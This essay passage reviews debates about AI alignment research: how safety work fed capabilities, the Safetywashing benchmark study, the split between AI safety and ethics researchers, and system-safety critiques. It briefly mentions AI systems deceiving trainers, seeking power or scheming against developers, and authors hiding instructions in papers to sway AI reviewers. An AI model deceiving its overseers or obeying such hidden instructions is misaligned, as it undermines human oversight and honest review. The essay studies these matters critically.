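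Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, makes a related complaint in a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. He argues that the field gave up clear thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, for "conformity to the ML ontology". An ontology here is the set of things a field recognises and has words for. Machine-learning researchers had words for rewards, datasets and test scores, but not for an agent that hides its intentions.

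Ngo has had trouble publishing on that subject himself. With Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann he wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which argued that networks trained by current methods could learn to deceive their trainers and seek power. According to *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, an online review of the paper, the reviewers liked the paper, but the chair vetoed it as "too speculative". ICLR later accepted it for its 2024 conference. This is one case, and the paper may have improved between the two decisions, but it suggests that years after *Concrete Problems* a paper could still be rejected because of its subject.

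It is harder to show that the sanitized version delayed open discussion until 2023. Stuart Russell had raised the danger at an AI conference in 2013 and, with Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark, in a newspaper article in 2014. One of the 2017 Asilomar principles mentioned existential risk. Krueger himself remembers being mocked for speaking plainly before the sanitized version existed, so more plain talk in 2016 might have achieved little. He also saw established professors become worried in 2021 and 2022, before the 2023 statement, and ChatGPT came out six months before the statement did. Progress in AI therefore probably influenced when researchers began to talk openly more than the wording of safety papers did.

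The omission seems to have affected what people learned, since most of the experts in Severin Field's 2025 survey had never come across instrumental convergence.

### Safety research that makes AI stronger

Many safety researchers had hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, argues that they helped the leading companies do nearly the reverse. He uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goals. He argues that people with this record, and a community that fails to hold them accountable, can't be trusted with great power, though he doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

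Ngo blames a style of reasoning he calls "pragmatic alignment". Researchers justified projects by their expected effect on the future, and colleagues almost never challenged those justifications in public. Since there are many possible futures, a clever person can usually find one in which an attractive job makes the world safer. Ngo includes himself in this criticism. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and he was horrified to discover he had once downvoted a post criticising the company because he was afraid of alienating it.

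His main evidence is the history of three chatbots.

| Company | Project | Safety reason | Later product |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | WebGPT, a model that could browse the web | A model that can look things up will be more honest | ChatGPT |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, trained on human feedback | Better alignment of models that hold conversations | Gemini |
| Anthropic | A general language assistant | Alignment researchers need a capable model to study | Claude |

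One member of the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said that language models were not very compelling to talk to before they were trained on human feedback, and that a real chatbot needed that training. Ngo finds the Anthropic case the most ironic, because the researchers described building a new and more capable assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. He sees little difference between the work in the human-feedback papers and what a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done.

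The overlap between safety and capabilities research may be hard to avoid. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people direct an AI probably also helps them make a more capable one. A robot vacuum cleaner that understands "clean under the sofa, but leave the cat alone" is both better aligned with its owner and a better product.

Ngo is harsher about a justification based on "overhangs". An overhang is an unused stock of some resource, such as computer chips, that could let AI improve dangerously fast once someone uses it. Some safety researchers concluded that faster progress now would use up the stock and slow later progress. But a person who speeds up algorithms for this reason has to assume that a shortage of chips will limit progress later, and a person who speeds up chip production has to assume that algorithms will. If both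 succeed, neither chips nor algorithms will limit later progress.

Ngo is less convincing on how much human feedback mattered to ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, thinks the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had simply trained the model on examples of good conversations. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the small InstructGPT model to one over a hundred times larger, but this comparison doesn't settle the question. He takes the larger model to have already learned from such examples, whereas OpenAI reported the result for the original GPT-3, which had not. He also acknowledges a caution from Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, that the small model had probably adapted too closely to the people judging it.

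### Measuring the overlap

Ngo relies on memories, private conversations and books about the companies. Richard Ren and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title means presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They collected the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of ability and combined them into one capability score per model. They then checked how closely each safety test ranked the models in the same order as that score. The usual measure of such agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

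$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and a value near 0 means the rankings have little to do with each other. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
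| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho$ is 0.9. For test B, they add up to 22, so $\rho$ is −0.1. A company could probably improve its result on test A by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety. This would be harder to do with test B.

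Ren and colleagues found that many real safety tests resembled test A. They recommended defining safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general ability. A high correlation between scores on a safety test and general ability does not show that work on the test made models more capable, since more capable models may do better at most things. A model that gives fewer false answers is also safer to rely on, even if it improved only because it was larger. The study is better evidence against companies' claims of progress than against any particular line of research.

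### The case for working on real systems

The most detailed defence came in a comment on Ngo's essay by the leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, whom Ngo calls Sam. Sam has an obvious stake in the matter but conceded that the overhang arguments looked bad in retrospect. According to the comment, Sam would have made the same choices in Christiano's position. If those choices had made the world worse, Sam wrote, that would be a reason to do different work.

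Sam defends human feedback as a scientific baseline for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If researchers tried debate first and it worked, they would not know whether the arguments had helped or whether human judgements alone would have been enough. Sam also thinks that practical uses help distinguish real insights from illusory ones, and doubts that anyone can recognise progress from argument alone.

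According to Sam, faster commercial progress does not show that the research was misdirected, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and almost any method that fixes them will help sell the product. Sam also listed ways the present is better than it could be. Current systems are capable of much more damage than they usually do. They write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor, and they are useful for work that cannot be graded automatically, including some safety research.

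Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. He prefers research that starts from curiosity about a surprising result, such as Owain Evans's work, to research that only tests whether a method works. Sam suggested an analogy, which Ngo liked, between safety researchers at AI companies and engineers who improve the aim of weapons to spare civilians, knowing this also makes their army more effective. Sam also admitted to now publishing less, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and colleagues worry about helping competitors. Because Sam defends the strategy, this admission is strong evidence that safety and capabilities research now overlap at Anthropic.

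Readers of *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, an earlier essay in Ngo's series, offered a simpler explanation. One thought that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, no other approach open to safety researchers may have worked much better. Another pointed out that some good alignment research exists because Anthropic exists, and that a different company in its place might have done less.

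Avoiding such work also has drawbacks. A researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote that in early 2023 the group had discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group published nothing about them and worked on theory instead. Outsiders gave it almost no credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has since improved. Colleagues can review and cite only work they can see, so credibility tends to go to those who publish useful methods.

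Both sides of this exchange accept that the boundary has blurred. Neither side can show whether the world would now be safer if safety researchers had kept away from language models.

### The rift with AI ethics

As safety researchers grew closer to the companies, they had little to do with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased hiring software. Krueger traces this rift to the mid-2010s and thinks it began with zero-sum reasoning like Kate Crawford's. In a 2016 newspaper article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford argued that worry about superintelligent machines was distracting people from discrimination by existing ones.

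*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, describes an objection that AI ethics and AI safety researchers each make to the other's work. Ethics researchers object that work on speculative disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming, which delays justice for them. Safety researchers object that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" often gives an engineer nothing specific to change in a model. Each argument has some force, but neither is a good reason to ignore the other side's results. For example, a method for explaining a network's decisions could help detect both deception and racial bias.

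Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues focus more on how the safety community forms its beliefs. In their 2024 study, they argue that the community's moral convictions are tied to its claims to knowledge, so outsiders need to understand the convictions to judge the claims. This is a fair warning about a community that recruits and funds its own members. But ethics researchers also start from moral convictions, and these alone don't make either group wrong.

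Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and three meetings devoted to ethics, fairness or security. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers, about 6% of the total, each with the score

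$$\frac{\text{safety keywords}}{\text{safety keywords} + \text{ethics keywords}}.$$

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Each author's score combines the scores of their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 |

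The safety and ethics literatures are almost the same size, and fewer than one paper in ten uses both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. They then traced chains of co-authors, in which each researcher has written with the next. They found that chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the two labels at random.

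The 83.1% figure probably overstates the rift. Each paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so sharing a paper pulls co-authors' scores together. Someone with three papers on bias who writes one on reward hacking with a safety specialist gets a mixed score, and two co-authors can never have scores at opposite extremes. The method would therefore find some clustering even if people chose their collaborators without regard to subject. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels, but shuffling doesn't remove this effect. Half of the authors with two or more papers had used both vocabularies, which suggests more contact than the 83.1% figure does.

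Their claim that the two communities depend on a few well-connected people is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the communities, but the figure was 86.4% with shuffled community labels. Most of this dependence seems to arise because a few people in the network write with many others.

The split between safety and fairness researchers predated the 2016 strategy, since fairness researchers had held their own NIPS workshop in 2014, but the strategy did little to close it. *Concrete Problems* left out fairness and privacy, which kept the agenda manageable but gave the two groups few reasons to work together.

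### What safety engineers already knew

Aviation and other industries have a tradition of accident prevention called system safety, which Roel Dobbe thinks AI researchers have largely ignored. He and Inioluwa Deborah Raji had previously criticised the 2016 agenda for neglecting organisations. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published the week before. The report concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk and concluded that the best available ones still had serious limitations. Dobbe thinks the experts should have expected this, because safety is a property of the whole system, which includes operators, managers, rules and incentives as well as the AI model.

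He draws on Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who treats safety as the management of hazards from design through to operation. She distinguishes safety from reliability. A robot vacuum cleaner may start at six every morning without fail, and a guest who doesn't know the schedule may trip over it in the dark even though every part worked. A robot that stops whenever its sensors give an unclear reading is unreliable as a cleaner but less likely to hurt anyone. Testing the first robot's software would not reveal the tripping hazard, which depends on the guest, the dark hallway and the owner who forgot to mention the schedule.

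Dobbe wrote his response quickly, ahead of a summit in Paris, and says it is not comprehensive. He also grants that the experts recognised the need for system safety, although they left it out of their summary. The 2021 revision of the *Concrete Problems* agenda had also included hazards in how people deploy a system. His criticism is therefore more about what researchers emphasise than about what they have overlooked.

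It is harder to say whether Leveson's methods would work for a general-purpose AI. An engineer can list the hazards of a vacuum cleaner because its uses are few and known, but the developer of a language model can't foresee everything that millions of people will ask it to do. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. A technical researcher could instead conclude that the model's own behaviour matters even more, because nobody can predict how people will use it. System safety seems most useful where a hospital or a government office uses AI for a particular purpose, and less useful for a model that may deceive its developers before it is deployed.

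### Research outside peer review

The early conference papers connected safety researchers with academia, but many later safety researchers publish elsewhere. Transformer reports that much of the work now happens at companies and at non-profits whose donors are close to effective altruism. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

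Some researchers say they avoid peer review partly because it takes too long. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might feel they have no time to write. Others doubt that review is worth the wait. Overworked reviewers sometimes hand the job to ChatGPT, which ICML has condemned. ICML has also had to forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable report. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter.

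The cost of training models also keeps some researchers out of universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers therefore think they need to join a company to work on the best models. According to the article, access varies within the companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

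Companies review research differently from conferences. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff who checked papers and blog posts before publication. The employee said that most of their comments were about how the work would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous, but companies have an obvious interest in such a filter because they have products to protect, which conference reviewers usually do not.

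Academics who study language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its answers, often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the main academic venues. Transformer also describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Its authors argue that in both cases a small group of committed researchers risked reading too much into the behaviour they saw. The authors take scheming seriously as a danger but want stronger evidence for it.

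Forums do provide some scrutiny. The head of a team at Anthropic wrote a long technical reply to Ngo's essay, and Ngo publicly withdrew one of his charges against Dario Amodei after seeing further evidence. At a conference, a much shorter exchange would have taken months. But nearly everyone in the discussion already knew the field's arguments, and several had worked at those companies. Such a forum is less likely to attract a language-processing specialist who recognises an old method, or a safety engineer who asks about the guest in the hallway. Krueger has warned LessWrong's readers that some established academics take them for overconfident beginners. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".
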